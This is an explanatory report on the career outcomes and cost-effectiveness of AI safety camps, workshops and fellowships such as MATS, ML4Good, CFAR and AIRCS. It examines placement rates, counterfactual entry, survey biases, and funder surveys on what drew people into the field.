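# Career outcomes and cost-effectiveness of AI safety camps and workshops

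## What the programs are and what it means for one to work

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. It is small and young. A few dozen people worked full time on the catastrophic risks of AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Some of that growth came from public interest in AI, and some came from fieldbuilding, the field's term for organized efforts to recruit and train people.

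Many of these organizations run immersive programs, i.e. camps, workshops, bootcamps and residential fellowships in which participants spend days or weeks together, mostly full-time. Participants usually pay little or nothing. Donors cover the rest, expecting that more people will work on AI safety as a result. It is difficult to establish whether more people do and what each additional one costs, even with the figures that programs publish about their alumni.

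### Formats, organizers and funders

The shortest programs last a few days. The Global Challenges Project holds three-day workshops where students discuss the risks from advanced AI and from biotechnology. *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*, its listing for a 2025 event in Oxford, gives a typical attendance of 20 to 35 and a ticket price of $35, which covers meals and lodging. The project planned six workshops for 2025, in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley. Kairos, a nonprofit that also runs a remote research mentorship program, has since taken over the series. Topaz, announcing the move for Kairos, described such workshops as an entry point, especially for generalists and people without a technical background. The aim is for participants to leave with enough motivation and knowledge to take a next step, rather than with a job offer.

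Camps run longer and often take younger people. The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) lasts ten days and has about 30 students aged 16 to 19 and a dozen staff, according to ESPR's *FAQ*. FABRIC, a nonprofit in Prague, runs it. FABRIC's *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* lists game theory, cryptography, mathematical logic, cognitive science and AI among the subjects. It also advertises a sister camp, the Program on AI and Reasoning, for students up to 21. Both camps are free, including meals and lodging. A 17-year-old at ESPR is years away from a first research job, so any effect on careers appears late and is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happens at university.

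Bootcamps take one to several weeks and teach skills that jobs in the field require. ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps for about 20 people, with a technical track and a governance track. Participants do 10 to 20 hours of preparatory work. Tuition, food and accommodation are free, and participants cover their own travel unless they need help. The spring 2026 round had sites in Western and Central Europe, Canada and South Africa. ML4Good looks for people who want to start a career in AI safety or move into it from another field, so a change of job within a year or two is a fair sign of success.

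Research fellowships last about three months and resemble a first research job. The best known is MATS, based mainly in Berkeley and London. Its January to April 2027 cohort offers twelve weeks of work under a mentor from an AI company or a safety organization, a stipend of $6,400 a month, a budget for computing power, and housing, meals and travel. Fellows can then apply for a six- to twelve-month extension, and more than 80% of those who apply get one. The autumn 2026 cohort runs for only ten weeks, as part of a move to three cohorts a year.

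Small nonprofits run all four programs, and a handful of philanthropic funders pay for much of the work. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project general support 2024* (2024) records a grant of $441,000 for student workshops, and its *FABRIC general support 2024* (2024) records an "exit grant" of $582,000, enough for about a year of operations. ESPR now names another funder, Carina Initiatives. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $140,382 for ML4Good's bootcamps. For MATS, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $2,321,550 to support the research projects of the winter 2024–25 cohort.

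None of these sums is the cost of a program. A grant may pay for several cohorts or only part of one, and other donors may pay for the rest, so dividing a grant by the number of attendees doesn't give a reliable cost per attendee.

Funders do not always fund these programs solely to place people in AI safety research. Open Philanthropy made an earlier grant of $340,000 for ESPR, which was then run by the nonprofit Center for Applied Rationality. According to Open Philanthropy's page on the center, it expected the camp to orient participants to problems that Open Philanthropy considered high impact. A student who went on to work on pandemics would satisfy that aim but would not be counted as an AI safety researcher.

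### What a placement figure leaves open

Programs that report on careers usually report a placement rate. MATS, for instance, puts the share of its pre-2026 alumni who now work in AI safety or security at 75%. Suppose that a physics graduate attends an eight-day bootcamp in April and starts at a safety organization in November. The bootcamp counts her as a success, and a reader could take that to mean any of the following:

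a. She works in AI safety. This makes her a placement, i.e. a participant who later works in AI safety, whatever the reason.

b. She would not work in AI safety if she had not attended. This makes her a counterfactual entrant.

c. She would have entered the field anyway, but later. This is acceleration.

d. The organization would not otherwise have found someone equally good for the job. The chance that it would have is called replacement.

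A placement rate is evidence for only the first of these, and two programs with identical alumni could publish quite different rates depending on their definitions. Each program has to decide whether to count a job at a large AI company, whether to count alumni on its own funded extension, and whether to divide by everyone who attended or only those who answered a survey.

Placement does not imply a counterfactual entrant, mainly because of the selection effect, which is the part of alumni success that comes from whom the program admitted rather than what it did for them. MATS applicants take a reasoning test, those who advance on its empirical track take a coding assessment of three to five hours, and mentors then rank candidates, often after their own interviews and work tests. Someone who passes all this would probably also do well with employers. Applicants' interest in the subject matters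 as much as their ability. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) points out that AI Safety Camp, which forms project teams around a research mentor, draws on people who already care about the subject, so those who seem to make rapid progress afterwards may not have needed the camp.

Acceleration is a real benefit, but a smaller one per person than a whole added career. Whether a program seems to have accelerated a career or added one also depends on when one checks. If the physics graduate would have entered the field after six years without the program, she looks like a counterfactual entrant after two years and a case of acceleration after ten. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years treat the difference as unimportant, because they think a researcher who arrives in six years arrives too late. Those who expect slower change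 have reason to give the six years gained less weight.

Informed people disagree most about replacement. 80,000 Hours, which does fieldbuilding itself and so is not neutral, argues that replacement is only partial. Some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what employers want, and those few tend to hold several offers. The best candidate is then often much better than the second-best, and some organizations struggle to hire anyone, particularly for senior posts. On this account, adding a strong person to the field adds nearly all of that person's work.

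The same guide cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, another fieldbuilding organization, that programs will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows in other kinds of work. With that many junior researchers looking for posts, the runner-up for a junior research job is likely to be good. This weakens the argument from scarcity for junior researchers, and it applies much better to managers, operations staff and senior researchers. A program's effect also depends on what happens to the runner-up. If she finds other safety work, the field has still gained a person. If the number of funded posts is the limit, she leaves, and the program has changed who does the job but not how many people do such jobs. An alumnus who founds a new organization displaces no runner-up, since there was no vacancy for anyone else to fill.

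### From placements to cost

These distinctions combine into a simple formula:

cost per net added researcher = total cost / (participants × placement rate × share counterfactual × share not replaced)

Total cost should include all program spending, including staff, venue, travel and stipends. The share counterfactual is the fraction of placements who would not have entered the field without the program. The same share can reflect a large effect on a few people or a smaller effect on many. For example, it is 40% if four of ten placements entered only because of the program and the other six would certainly have entered anyway, and it is also 40% if each of the ten had a 60% chance of entering anyway. The share not replaced is one minus the chance of replacement.

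An invented example shows how much the results can differ. A bootcamp spends $200,000 on 40 participants. Ten of them later work in AI safety. Four of those ten would not have done so otherwise, and for two of those four, the employer would not have found anyone as good.

| Who counts | Number | Cost per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Placements | 10 | $20,000 |
| Counterfactual entrants | 4 | $50,000 |
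| Net added researchers | 2 | $100,000 |

All three figures describe the same bootcamp, and someone could present any of them as its "cost per researcher", but they require different information. A list of participants and a search of public career profiles give a reasonable count of placements. Counting counterfactual entrants requires judging what participants would have done without the bootcamp, and the last row requires knowledge that only employers have. Errors in these inputs carry over into the cost figures. If two of the ten placements were counterfactual instead of four, the cost per net added researcher would double to $200,000.

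Published arguments sometimes rely on an assumed figure for how much a program changed its participants' careers. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in the field. It argues that even if the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join, the effect equals nearly 100 careers. The 10% is meant to be cautious, but it isn't based on any measurement, and the calculation leaves out replacement. If the true figure were 2%, the same calculation would give about 20 careers, and at 30% it would give about 300.

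The formula gives no value to acceleration. In the invented example, six of the people placed would have entered the field anyway. If the bootcamp brought each of them in half a year early, it added three years of research that the table omits. The formula also leaves out the time employers save when a selective program has already screened the candidates.

A more serious problem is that a headcount gives every researcher equal weight. 80,000 Hours holds that the top performers produce far more than their peers, and some organizers therefore run a cohort of fifteen mainly for the best three. If they are right, a headcount could badly understate what a program achieves. But outstanding people are also the most likely to have entered the field by another route, so a program may deserve the least credit for the participants with the most valuable careers. There is no formula for weighing these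 two considerations.

### Why asking alumni is weak evidence

The obvious way to find the share counterfactual is to ask alumni whether they would have done the same work without the program. This costs little, and alumni know things that outsiders do not, e.g. whether they had another offer at the time or had already heard of AI safety. Such surveys are also common in other fields. Managers of job-training programs often rely on them because they cannot afford a full evaluation, according to *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, a book by Smith, Whalley and Wilcox on whether the practice is sound.

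Smith, Whalley and Wilcox tested this in an earlier paper, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, using data from an experimental evaluation of the US Job Training Partnership Act in which a randomly chosen control group did not receive the training. Nobody can observe the effect on a single person, so they estimated it both from differences in effect between subgroups and by assuming that people would have kept the same rank order with or without the program. The estimates were unrelated to participants' own ratings of the program. Those ratings did rise with the amount of service participants had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had improved since before the program.

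One would expect that pattern from hindsight. A person who had no job before a course and has one afterwards credits the course, but she can't know whether she would have found a job without it. AI safety alumni are very different from the job seekers in that experiment, and some may reason about counterfactuals more carefully, but they can't know what would have happened without the program either. Hindsight can also mislead in the other direction, since successful people sometimes underrate the help they had.

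Gratitude biases participants' answers in the program's favor. The organization surveying them has given them free teaching, often free food and lodging, and in many cases new friends. 80,000 Hours lists participants' gratitude among the rewards of fieldbuilding work. But people can appreciate a program that doesn't achieve its aim. NextBillion, a site on business and development, published an account of an advisory service for farmers whose users were more often "promoters" than "detractors" in a perception survey. An evaluation that included a randomized trial found that the service had failed in its primary objective, which was to increase farmers' knowledge of good agricultural practice.

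Non-response adds a further bias, even when every answer is accurate, because alumni who left the field have little reason to fill in a form about it. In the invented bootcamp, ten of the 40 participants got placements, a rate of 25%. If 20 people answer the survey, including nine of the ten who were placed, the response rate (the share of people asked who answered) is 50% and the survey shows a placement rate of 45%. Applying that rate to all 40 participants gives 18 placements at about $11,000 each, a little over half the real cost per placement. An unsigned analysis of the 2025 MATS alumni survey, which had 123 respondents, describes the survey as opt-in and heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni.

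Asking participants about facts at the time of application (other offers, other applications, prior knowledge of the field) helps somewhat, because it leaves less room for reconstruction than asking what would have happened without the program. The direct remedy is to compare participants with similar people who did not attend, whose careers show what might have happened anyway. None of the best-known programs has published such a comparison.

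## Early workshops and camps: CFAR, AIRCS and ESPR

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the San Francisco Bay Area nonprofit that once ran ESPR, did try comparisons, though not of careers. CFAR teaches techniques for reasoning and making decisions, mostly in four-day workshops. Its founders hoped that some of their trainees would work on the world's most important problems, and in 2016 it began to focus on what its alumni were doing about the risks from AI.

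Several other immersive programs developed around CFAR between 2012 and 2020. The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was a three-week training for prospective AI safety researchers. CFAR ran it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety, paid for it. The two organizations later ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) together. Two others, SPARC and ESPR, were summer camps for gifted teenagers.

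These programs were all held in person and lasted between a few days and a few weeks, so their format is as close to that of a short residential program as any in the literature. The standard CFAR workshop is less similar in content, because it was not about AI safety and many people attended to become more productive or less stuck.

### The trial and the longitudinal study

For an early "minicamp", the organizers admitted the 25 applicants they most wanted and used those who had passed a first screening but failed the last one as a comparison group. Because they knew the two groups differed, they also noted which applicants had narrowly missed admission and planned to check whether these people looked more like the participants or like the rest of the comparison group.

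In summer 2012, CFAR randomized admission on a very small scale and surveyed participants a year later. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) reports that the trial found increases in general self-efficacy (the tendency to see problems as solvable and oneself as able to solve them) and in emotional stability. Keys, who worked for CFAR, warns that the small sample and large number of outcomes make a false positive more likely and tend to inflate any effects found. The trial findings he gives concern personality, not careers. CFAR expected to randomize admissions again in 2015, but its 2017 impact report mentions no second trial.

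The 2015 study had no control group. CFAR decided that randomizing would be too expensive, since it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them from attending for a year. Instead, it surveyed participants about a week before their workshop and again about a year afterwards. Of the 196 people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015 and completed the first survey, 135 (69%) completed the second. Their average age was about 27.

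Keys measured well-being, personality, habits and productivity. He expressed changes in standard deviations; a change of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of pre-workshop scores. The largest improvement, 0.45, was in how people said they approached projects, e.g. whether they planned for obstacles. Satisfaction with work, school or career rose by 0.36 and happiness by 0.19. Income, hours worked and scores on a reasoning test did not change, although the study had too few participants to detect much change in the reasoning scores.

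None of this measures whether anyone changed careers. The closest measure is career satisfaction, which could rise because a participant found a better job or felt better about their existing one. Keys says that participants' impact on the world was not a focus of the study.

The study is more useful as evidence about nonresponse bias in surveys. Keys suspected that people who gained little would be less likely to answer, so he compared early and late respondents, assuming that those who needed several reminders resemble those who never replied. On a composite of the measures that had improved, the first tenth of respondents had gained 1.29 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.54 for all respondents. Extending the trend to nonrespondents gave an estimate of 0.51 for the whole group. CFAR also followed up with participants from the two most recent workshops until 88% had answered,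 and the average gain for those workshops was again 0.54.

Non-response seems to have biased the results little at a response rate of 69%, though a survey that reached only the most eager tenth would have more than doubled the apparent effect. Career surveys could use both checks with almost no extra work. But these checks address only missing answers, not what participants would have been like after a year without a workshop. Keys argues that most of these traits barely change in people's twenties, and that people who answered after fifteen months had improved no more than those who answered after six. This makes ordinary personal growth a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out that people sign up when they are ready to make a change.

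People still rely on the study, sometimes too heavily. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a participant's account from a decade later, compares the study's effect sizes with that of antidepressants, typically around 0.3 over placebo. But the antidepressant figure excludes the improvement seen in a control group, and CFAR's study had no control group.

### What CFAR's alumni went on to do

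CFAR took up careers in a separate survey, which it sent to alumni in May 2016 and again, with more room for written answers, in June 2017. It asked whether their positive impact on the world had increased because of CFAR and, if so, what they were doing differently. CFAR staff then read each answer and counted a person as having an "increase in expected impact" if three things seemed true:

a. the person's current path was high-impact;

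b. it was substantially better than the path the person had been on before;

c. CFAR had played a significant role in the change.

CFAR (2017) counted 159 such people among its 894 alumni, or 18%. It sorted them by their main type of work.

| Main type of work | People |
|---|---|
| Donations | 32 |
| On a path to a technical AI safety career, no job or track record yet | 28 |
| Other work inspired by effective altruism | 27 |
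| Organizations in effective altruism or AI, e.g. GiveWell, DeepMind, OpenAI | 19 |
| Leading or helping to run local groups and events | 17 |
| Worked at or collaborated with MIRI | 15 |
| Worked with CFAR, SPARC or ESPR | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

Much of the early money and staff for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it.

Most of the 159 alumni were not AI safety researchers. A donor could be counted for giving an extra $5,000, and the 28 people on a path to technical work had taken concrete steps but had no job in the field. Alumni who already had AI safety jobs would mainly be in the MIRI row or the row for other organizations, which together hold 34 people, just under 4% of alumni. Some of those 34 did other work, for example at GiveWell, which mostly evaluates global health charities, and some had only collaborated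 with MIRI.

The survey comes closer to counting counterfactual entrants than to counting placements, because an alumnus who worked in AI safety but owed little to CFAR would fail the third test. But CFAR could have played "a significant role" in a decision without being necessary for it, and CFAR's own staff judged whether it had played that role.

About half the alumni did not answer, but CFAR cautiously calculated its success rate out of all 894, in effect counting nearly all nonrespondents as failures. It may also have missed some successes among respondents, since it put about a quarter of them in the "no increase" group only because they had written too little to judge. CFAR did not report program costs with these counts, so they can't be used to calculate a cost per researcher.

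Among people whom CFAR had noted as involved in effective altruism or the rationality community (a loose network of people interested in reasoning better) before they came, 32% had an increase in expected impact, compared with 14% of the others. CFAR also rated the size of each person's increase on a scale from 0.1 to 10. By this measure, a participant in an AI-focused program, such as the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, gained roughly 3.3 times as much as a participant in a standard workshop. That ratio is the average of two methods. Giving full credit to every program a person attended produced a ratio of 3.7, and crediting only the first program produced 2.9.

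Some or all of this gap could be a selection effect, and CFAR says that its predictors of success need not be causes. The gap therefore does not show that programs about AI safety are three times as effective at producing AI safety work.

In July 2017 CFAR asked for interviews with 29 of its highest-impact alumni. Two did not respond or did not want a profile, and CFAR dropped five more because it seemed not to have affected their path much. Of the remaining 22, 12 were included for their work on AI safety. Alumni who are asked "did we help?" may say yes out of politeness, so the interviewers tried to counter this by asking what "counterfactual you" would be doing. Alumni could then say, without being ungracious, that they would be doing valuable work anyway. This is a good question that other alumni surveys could easily use.

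All 12 people in AI safety knew about the topic before they came to CFAR, and for eight of them it was already a major focus. CFAR had marked most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. Staff judged that for 13 of the 22, the gain was worth at least as much as a new hire at an effective altruism organization. The profiles behind that judgment are private, so nobody outside CFAR can check it. CFAR acknowledges that the method would also tend to miss anyone whom CFAR had drawn away from more valuable work.

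### Guesses by the people who were hired

Earlier in 2017, CFAR published case studies of named people, in which a few alumni gave numerical estimates of CFAR's counterfactual effect on them. CFAR (2017) deliberately chose people whose work bore on existential risk, so the case studies are its best examples rather than a representative sample.

Jessica Taylor attended a workshop in January 2015 while planning to do machine learning research at Google, and joined MIRI that August. She estimated a 10% to 50% chance that she would never have joined without the workshop. Patrick LaVictoire attended in 2012 and joined MIRI in 2015. He guessed that CFAR had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%, though he did not expect to be well calibrated. If he was right, half of his chance of joining came from CFAR. Together, the two hires count as 0.6 to 1 counterfactual entrants.

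The 2015 Summer Fellows Program accelerated Scott Garrabrant's move to MIRI. When he attended, he was a graduate student in mathematics and had already made progress on some of MIRI's research problems. Afterwards he finished his doctorate in five months and joined MIRI that December. He guessed that without the program he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken a postdoc instead. Gaining half a year could be valuable, because Nate Soares, MIRI's director at the time, regarded the research that Garrabrant then led as MIRI's most important result in five years.

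Soares also thought that MIRI was so short of suitable people between 2013 and 2016 that, if one of its researchers had not joined, it would probably have had a smaller team rather than hired someone else. He was describing one unusual employer when the field was tiny.

One of the people behind the Summer Fellows Program said in a public exchange that getting a single very talented person to become an alignment researcher in three weeks, when that person otherwise would not have, counted as a resounding success. He or she did not think it was possible to convert half the participants. By that standard, the Garrabrant case matters more than any placement rate. In its case studies, CFAR names two other 2015 participants who went on to related work, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Eric Bruylant, but does not say how many people attended, so the case studies do not give a placement rate either. Both men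 were already interested in AI safety when they arrived.

### AIRCS as a workshop and a job interview

From February 2018, CFAR and MIRI ran AIRCS about nine times a year, with about 15 participants at each workshop of four days and five nights. That makes about 135 places a year, but fewer individuals attended, since one of MIRI's collaborators estimated that he had been to eight or ten workshops. Participants, mostly computer scientists or mathematicians, discussed AI risk in small groups and practiced applying CFAR's techniques to it.

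MIRI covered the direct expenses and lent researchers to help teach, because it was recruiting for its research programs. The pandemic interrupted the workshops, and they did not resume when in-person events became possible again, mainly because MIRI had ended those programs. Neither MIRI nor CFAR seems to have published a count of the people MIRI hired through AIRCS. This is unfortunate because MIRI paid for its own recruitment and could have compared the cost per hire through AIRCS with that of other methods.

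Instead, there is a detailed public account by a participant whom MIRI turned down. He was a former postdoc in logic and automata theory who applied after seeing a call for software engineers in February 2019. MIRI gave him an online quiz, two one-hour interviews and a two-day paid programming task, and invited him to AIRCS before deciding. About half a week after the workshop, the recruiter told him that MIRI would not proceed for the time being.

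He found the combination awkward because some sessions encouraged people to talk about their feelings, and he took part knowing that a prospective employer was in the room. The recruiter replied in public, disputing some of his recollections but confirming that the workshop had been decisive. Before it, the recruiter had doubted that the candidate knew enough about AI safety to be a good fit right away, but thought him able enough to be worth the gamble. Another organizer stressed that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program and that she hoped participants would go on to various AI safety careers.

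If MIRI had hired him, AIRCS would have had a placement to report, but he had applied before he had any contact with the workshop and had done well on the tests. The workshop would have helped by letting MIRI take a closer look at him. That can be very valuable, and it may lead an employer to hire someone it would reject on paper. AIRCS was also trying to persuade computer scientists to consider AI safety for the first time, which is a different service. A count of hires would combine the two, so an evaluator would need to know which participants had already applied to MIRI when they accepted the invitation.

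### SPARC, ESPR and counts of notable alumni

The first SPARC took place in August 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Its students are now around thirty, old enough for their career paths to be clear, but neither SPARC nor ESPR appears to have published figures on what its former students do. The alumni survey doesn't provide these figures either. It went to CFAR's alumni rather than the camps' students, and the 13 people it lists under CFAR, SPARC and ESPR are people who worked with those programs. The remaining evidence on the camps is indirect, such as funder surveys in which people already in the field named what had led them to it.

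Listing a selective camp's most impressive alumni, as supporters tend to do when there is no data, doesn't show how many of them would have entered AI safety without the camp. In a hypothetical example, a camp takes 200 students with exceptional talent for mathematics, and ten years later 20 of them work in AI safety. If 8% of equally talented and curious students enter the field without any camp, 16 of the 20 would have done so anyway and the camp added four. If the figure is 2%, the camp added 16.

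For example, four of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, attended CFAR workshops, and one of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, called CFAR instrumental in the institute's birth. But Tegmark and another founder, Jaan Tallinn, had already worked together on a conference in 2011, and in 2013 they wanted to do something more about existential risk. The story of another founder, Victoria Krakovna, is better evidence for CFAR's influence than the number of founders who attended, because it gives a sequence of events that one can examine. Krakovna had given AI safety little thought before she attended a forerunner of the CFAR workshops in 2011. People she met there drew her into the Boston rationality community, through which she met Tallinn and Tegmark, and she later joined DeepMind's safety team.

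A complete count of alumni in the field reliably shows only the maximum number of students who entered because of the camp, and a partial list of famous names does not show even that. A camp with 20 alumni in the field cannot have produced more than 20 counterfactual entrants among its students, so its cost per counterfactual entrant is at least its cost per placement.

### What a funder relied on in 2019

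In the *April 2019* write-ups of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from pooled donations, fund manager Oliver Habryka recommended $150,000 for CFAR. He thought its introductory workshops had done good by spreading norms of careful reasoning, by making people already working on existential risk more effective, and by recruitment, meaning that CFAR had moved many people from passive membership of the community to strong social ties with those working on existential risk.

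Habryka cited no alumni counts or survey results for any of this, although CFAR's impact report had been out for more than a year. He relied on his own observations and his knowledge of the people involved. He disclosed that he worked in the same building as CFAR and was technically its employee, because it gave operational support to LessWrong, the website he ran. These ties put him in a good position to observe CFAR but also made him less independent of it.

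He was unsure whether CFAR's past results would continue. He said that all of the founding staff and many other early employees had left or stepped back, though he was unsure how far this applied to the executive director. The remaining staff seemed less interested in the introductory workshops, which he considered one of CFAR's best routes to impact. He was positive about the programmer workshops that CFAR ran with MIRI, but thought donations made less difference there because he expected MIRI to fund them anyway. The main reason to pay immediately was that CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser and might otherwise have to lay people off.

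The same manager was more skeptical of AI Safety Camp, which was then changing its format to a workshop for choosing topics followed by a research retreat. In the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 write-ups, he said it was the recommendation he was most uncertain about, because he had received little evidence about either of the last two camps. The camp's website showed that every participant in the second camp had produced a paper, code or something similar, which he counted in its favor. But he could not find any alignment researcher who had commented on the work, so he doubted that newcomers were getting the feedback they needed.

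After approving the grant, Habryka learned that some of the feedback he had used was about a different event, a summer school with some of the same organizers. He had also meant to talk to the organizers before renewing the grant but ran out of time. The camp still received the money, but he wrote that he would not fund another without spending significantly more time investigating the program.

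## Two funder surveys of what drew people into the field

Habryka judged CFAR and AI Safety Camp mainly from what he and his contacts had seen. Open Philanthropy had the staff and money to be more systematic. In 2020 and again in 2023, it asked a few hundred people who were doing promising work, or seemed likely to, what had led them to it. It started with people whose careers seemed to be going well, whereas CFAR had started its alumni survey with everyone who attended a program and asked what became of them.

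Asking people in the field what drew them in lets a funder compare a summer camp, a blog and a student club using the same question, but it leaves out everyone who attended the camp and then did something else. Neither survey evaluates an immersive program separately, and camps, workshops and bootcamps account for only a small part of the answers.

### Whom Open Philanthropy asked in 2020

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for building the effective altruism community, ran the first survey between September and November 2020. Rose (2021) published the results the following August as *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*. The invitation-only survey targeted people who did, or wanted to do, longtermist work, which aims to improve the very long-run future, for example by preventing catastrophes from AI or engineered pandemics. Some respondents worked on AI safety, and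 others on biosecurity or on growing the effective altruism community.

Open Philanthropy asked advisers in these fields to recommend people whose careers they expected to be unusually valuable. As a rough guide, an adviser should be willing to give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person from being magically barred from the field. It also asked them to favor people whose prospects they had come to rate much more highly since mid-2017, because it cared most about recent influences. This only partly worked. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, and Rose thinks most of the effects they reported happened between 2015 and 2018.

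Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) completed the survey. That is a very high response rate for a questionnaire that typically took around three hours, although the $200 payment must have helped. Non-response is therefore a minor problem here, unlike in CFAR's alumni survey.

The choice of whom to invite matters more. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that some of the advisers worked at organizations the survey asked about, and these advisers would tend to know the people their own organizations had helped. Leaders of several of these organizations, including CFAR, also gave feedback on the survey's design. The resulting group was unusual in other ways too. Open Philanthropy reports that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and that 39% had a doctorate or were working toward one.

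### How the answers became credit

Open Philanthropy turned the answers into four "impact metrics", each of which measures an influence's share of credit in a different way:

a. Top factors. Respondents brainstormed anything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact above that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds. They then chose the four most important factors. The metric is the number of times people chose an item, divided by all 867 choices.

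b. Mentions. This is the percentage of respondents who brought up an item anywhere in the brainstorm, whether or not it made their top four.

c. Impact points. Respondents saw a table of 34 influences (organizations, written works, and places for discussion such as forums and local groups) and rated how much each had helped or hindered them.

d. Top influences. Respondents named the three items in the table that had helped them most. The metric is again an item's share of all the choices.

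"Slightly helped" was worth 1 impact point, "helped" 3 and "helped me a lot" 10. The three levels of hindrance were worth −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use each of the two most extreme ratings at most three times. They could also tick several ratings for the same influence, and Rose averaged them. For example, someone who felt that a forum had slightly hindered them (−1) but had also helped them (+3) gave it 1 point. An influence's share was its total points divided by the total for all influences.

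Each metric also had a weighted version. A small group of advisers gave every respondent a confidential number for the expected value of their career, and Rose multiplied the respondent's answers by it. If two people say that an organization helped them a lot, and one has a weight of 100 and the other a weight of 20, the first contributes 1,000 weighted points and the second 200. Most weights were below 100 and a few were much larger, so a handful of respondents had a large effect on the weighted results. Open Philanthropy describes the weights as highly uncertain guesses, but the main results barely changed when it dropped the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights.

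OpenAI scored very well on the weighted metrics but much worse on the unweighted ones, because its employees tended to have high weights and to rate their employer as helpful. Working at OpenAI may well have increased what these people could achieve, but that is different from drawing them into the field.

The scoring also leaves no separate figure in the published results for AIRCS or the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, the programs that most resemble a short residential program. When a respondent named either one as a top factor or top influence, Rose split the credit equally between MIRI and CFAR, as CFAR's Anna Salamon had recommended. This is reasonable for judging organizations.

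The question format changed the rankings considerably. In the weighted results, local effective altruism groups came first or tied for first when respondents answered without the table, but fourth or seventh with it. Open Philanthropy came first or second with the table and 13th or 15th without it. Open Philanthropy suggests mostly ignoring its ranking, since respondents may have been crediting it for funding other items and knew that it would see their names. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% contradicted themselves by naming one organization, work or forum among their top factors and then choosing a different one over it in the later question.

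Rose suspects that some people, when asked whether an organization helped them, instead answer whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of real effects they had forgotten, so he doesn't conclude that the unprompted answers are better overall. He recommends giving the four metrics about equal weight. That is sensible for a general ranking, but the unprompted top factors seem the most relevant to who entered the field because of a program, since respondents had to think of the program themselves and rank it above every other influence. This metric is also the noisiest because the counts are small. CFAR came fourth on the unweighted version with fewer than 16 people naming it.

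### What the 2020 answers showed

The survey answers suggested that impact was spread more evenly across community-building efforts than Open Philanthropy had thought it might be. The highest-scoring influences received about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest-scoring ones, and none received more than 10% of the total. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts had more than 100 times as much impact as the rest.

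Some of this evenness probably comes from the method. A person who owes an entire career to one workshop can give it only ten times the points of a blog that slightly helped. The 34 influences were also ones the funder already expected to matter, so the table mostly omits the many efforts that changed nobody. The scores measure total impact, not adjusted for an influence's size or cost. A large organization and a tiny camp could therefore have very different scores and be equally cost-effective, or have similar scores and differ greatly in cost-effectiveness.

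Among the 34 influences, organizations received 60–70% of the credit, written works 20–30%, and forums and groups 10–20%. These percentages exclude the many factors that were not on the list. In the top-factors question, about 62% of choices were things like a supportive family, an altruistic temperament or conversations about AI, which Rose did not assign to any particular person or influence. Of the remaining 38%, organizations received roughly 40% and specific people 30%. Organizations therefore accounted for about 15% of all choices.

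The large share credited to specific people suggests that surveys of this kind could underrate events whose main purpose is to bring people together. Someone who meets a future mentor at a four-day workshop may later name the mentor rather than the workshop.

The influences that did consistently well across several metrics included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs the EA Global conferences), local and university groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. CFAR, OpenAI and the website LessWrong were in a second tier, which did as well as the top group on some metrics and clearly worse on others. CFAR's credit covered both its main workshops and its support for the AI safety programs it ran with MIRI, so the result doesn't show which of the two had more influence. The result is consistent with CFAR's own finding that a substantial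 minority of its alumni had changed direction, but it doesn't show how many did.

Rose classed ten of the 34 influences as associated with the rationality community. Respondents more often felt negatively about these than about the others and more often called them a hindrance, though some of the ten scored well and some had a large positive effect overall. Rose published the spread of the scores but not a score for each influence, so it is unclear how CFAR did.

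Reports of harm were rare, with negative ratings making up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, an open survey with about ten times as many respondents, personal contacts and 80,000 Hours were among the influences that the most people credited with a large positive effect. They were also the two that the most people said had harmed their involvement (13.2% and 9.6%). Rethink Priorities thinks this is probably because more people had encountered them. Wider reach also increases the number of people who report a positive effect.

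### Hearing about the ideas at school

The 2020 survey is also indirectly relevant to camps for teenagers. Half the respondents had first heard of effective altruism or a related set of ideas by age 20, and 27% had by 18. When Open Philanthropy asked what the best age to hear of them would have been, the average and median answers were both about 16. Many respondents wished they had known before choosing what to study at university. Only five wished they had heard later, and three of them had heard at 18 or younger.

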